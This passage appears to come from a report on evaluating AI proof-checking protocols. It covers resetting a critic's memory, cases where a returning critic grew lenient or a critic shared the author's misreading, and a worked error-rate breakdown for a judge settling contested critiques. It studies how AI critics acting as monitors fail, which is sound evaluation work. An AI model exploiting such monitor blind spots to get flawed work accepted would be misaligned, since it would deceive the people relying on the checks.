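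*DIAGPaper* set its cut-off score using records of how authors edited their papers after review, treating an edit as a sign that the author had accepted the criticism. Like labels based on acceptance, a cut-off fitted to those edits may reproduce the human authors' mistakes.

### Fresh and returning critics

In ProofCouncil, the critic normally remembers earlier rounds, which helps it check whether the author has dealt with its objections. The system resets that memory every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier rounds accepts a proof, a critic with no memory of them must also accept it before the system submits it.

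On one problem, the returning critic accepted versions of the proof in seven rounds, and the fresh critic rejected all of them. The human referees later judged the proof incomplete, so the fresh critic was right. The returning critic may have become more lenient as the author addressed its complaints one by one. A protocol that relied on the returning critic alone would have submitted the proof at the first acceptance.

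Fresh critics aren't reliably better judges, though. On another problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions. On a third, a critic accepted a proof that depended on a claim its cited references didn't support. Schmitt and colleagues describe individual cases but don't give error rates for each kind of critic. A fresh critic could simply be harder to satisfy. An evaluator could test this by giving fresh and returning critics the same proofs and comparing how often each group accepts the sound ones and the unsound ones.

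A fresh start also can't remove a mistake that author and critic share. In a separate trial on open problems from researchers, two of the 21 outputs that received a human verdict solved an easier version of the question. Schmitt and colleagues think the critic is unlikely to catch such errors because it interprets the problem the same way the author does. The mathematicians who submitted the problems could see the mismatch, but the recorded $213 per problem doesn't include their time.

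### When a third agent decides

If a judge settles disputes, an error can come from the author's decision to contest or from the judge's ruling. Suppose the author contests 80% of invalid critiques and 10% of valid ones, and accepts the rest. The judge upholds 90% of justified contests, meaning those against invalid critiques, and 20% of unjustified ones. The protocol's error rates are

wrongful acceptance = 20% + (80% × 10%) = 28%

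wrongful rejection = 10% × 20% = 2%

The full breakdown shows where each error arises:

| Critique | Author | Judge | Share of that kind of critique | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Accepts | Not involved | 20% | Wrongful acceptance by the author |
| Invalid | Contests | Overrules the author | 8% | Wrongful acceptance by the judge |
| Invalid | Contests | Upholds the contest | 72% | Correct refusal |
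| Valid | Accepts | Not involved | 90% | Correct acceptance |
| Valid | Contests | Overrules the author | 8% | Author's mistake corrected |
| Valid | Contests | Upholds the contest | 2% | Wrongful rejection by both |

If the author's decision were final, wrongful acceptance would be 20% and wrongful rejection 10%. The judge lowers wrongful rejection by 8 percentage points and raises wrongful acceptance by the same amount, so balanced accuracy stays at 85%. If both errors are equally harmful, the judge reduces total harm only when more than half of the critiques are valid, and that reduction must also be worth the cost of running the judge.

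The direction of that change doesn't depend on the numbers. A judge who hears only contested critiques can correct an author's wrongful rejections but not its wrongful acceptances. Even a perfect judge would leave wrongful acceptance at 20%, so a team can lower that rate only by changing the author's behaviour.

The author could contest every critique, so that the judge decides them all. If the judge were as accurate on the newly contested critiques as on those contested now, wrongful acceptance would fall to 10% and wrongful rejection would rise to 20%. However, the newly contested critiques may be harder to judge. The judge would also hear 100 cases per 100 critiques instead of 45, assuming equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques.

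For that reason, the evaluator should measure the judge's accuracy on contests the author actually brings, and repeat the measurement if the author changes. The evaluator could also send the judge a random sample of uncontested critiques to see whether it catches the invalid ones that the author accepts. A team could then estimate the benefit of using the judge more widely before paying for it.
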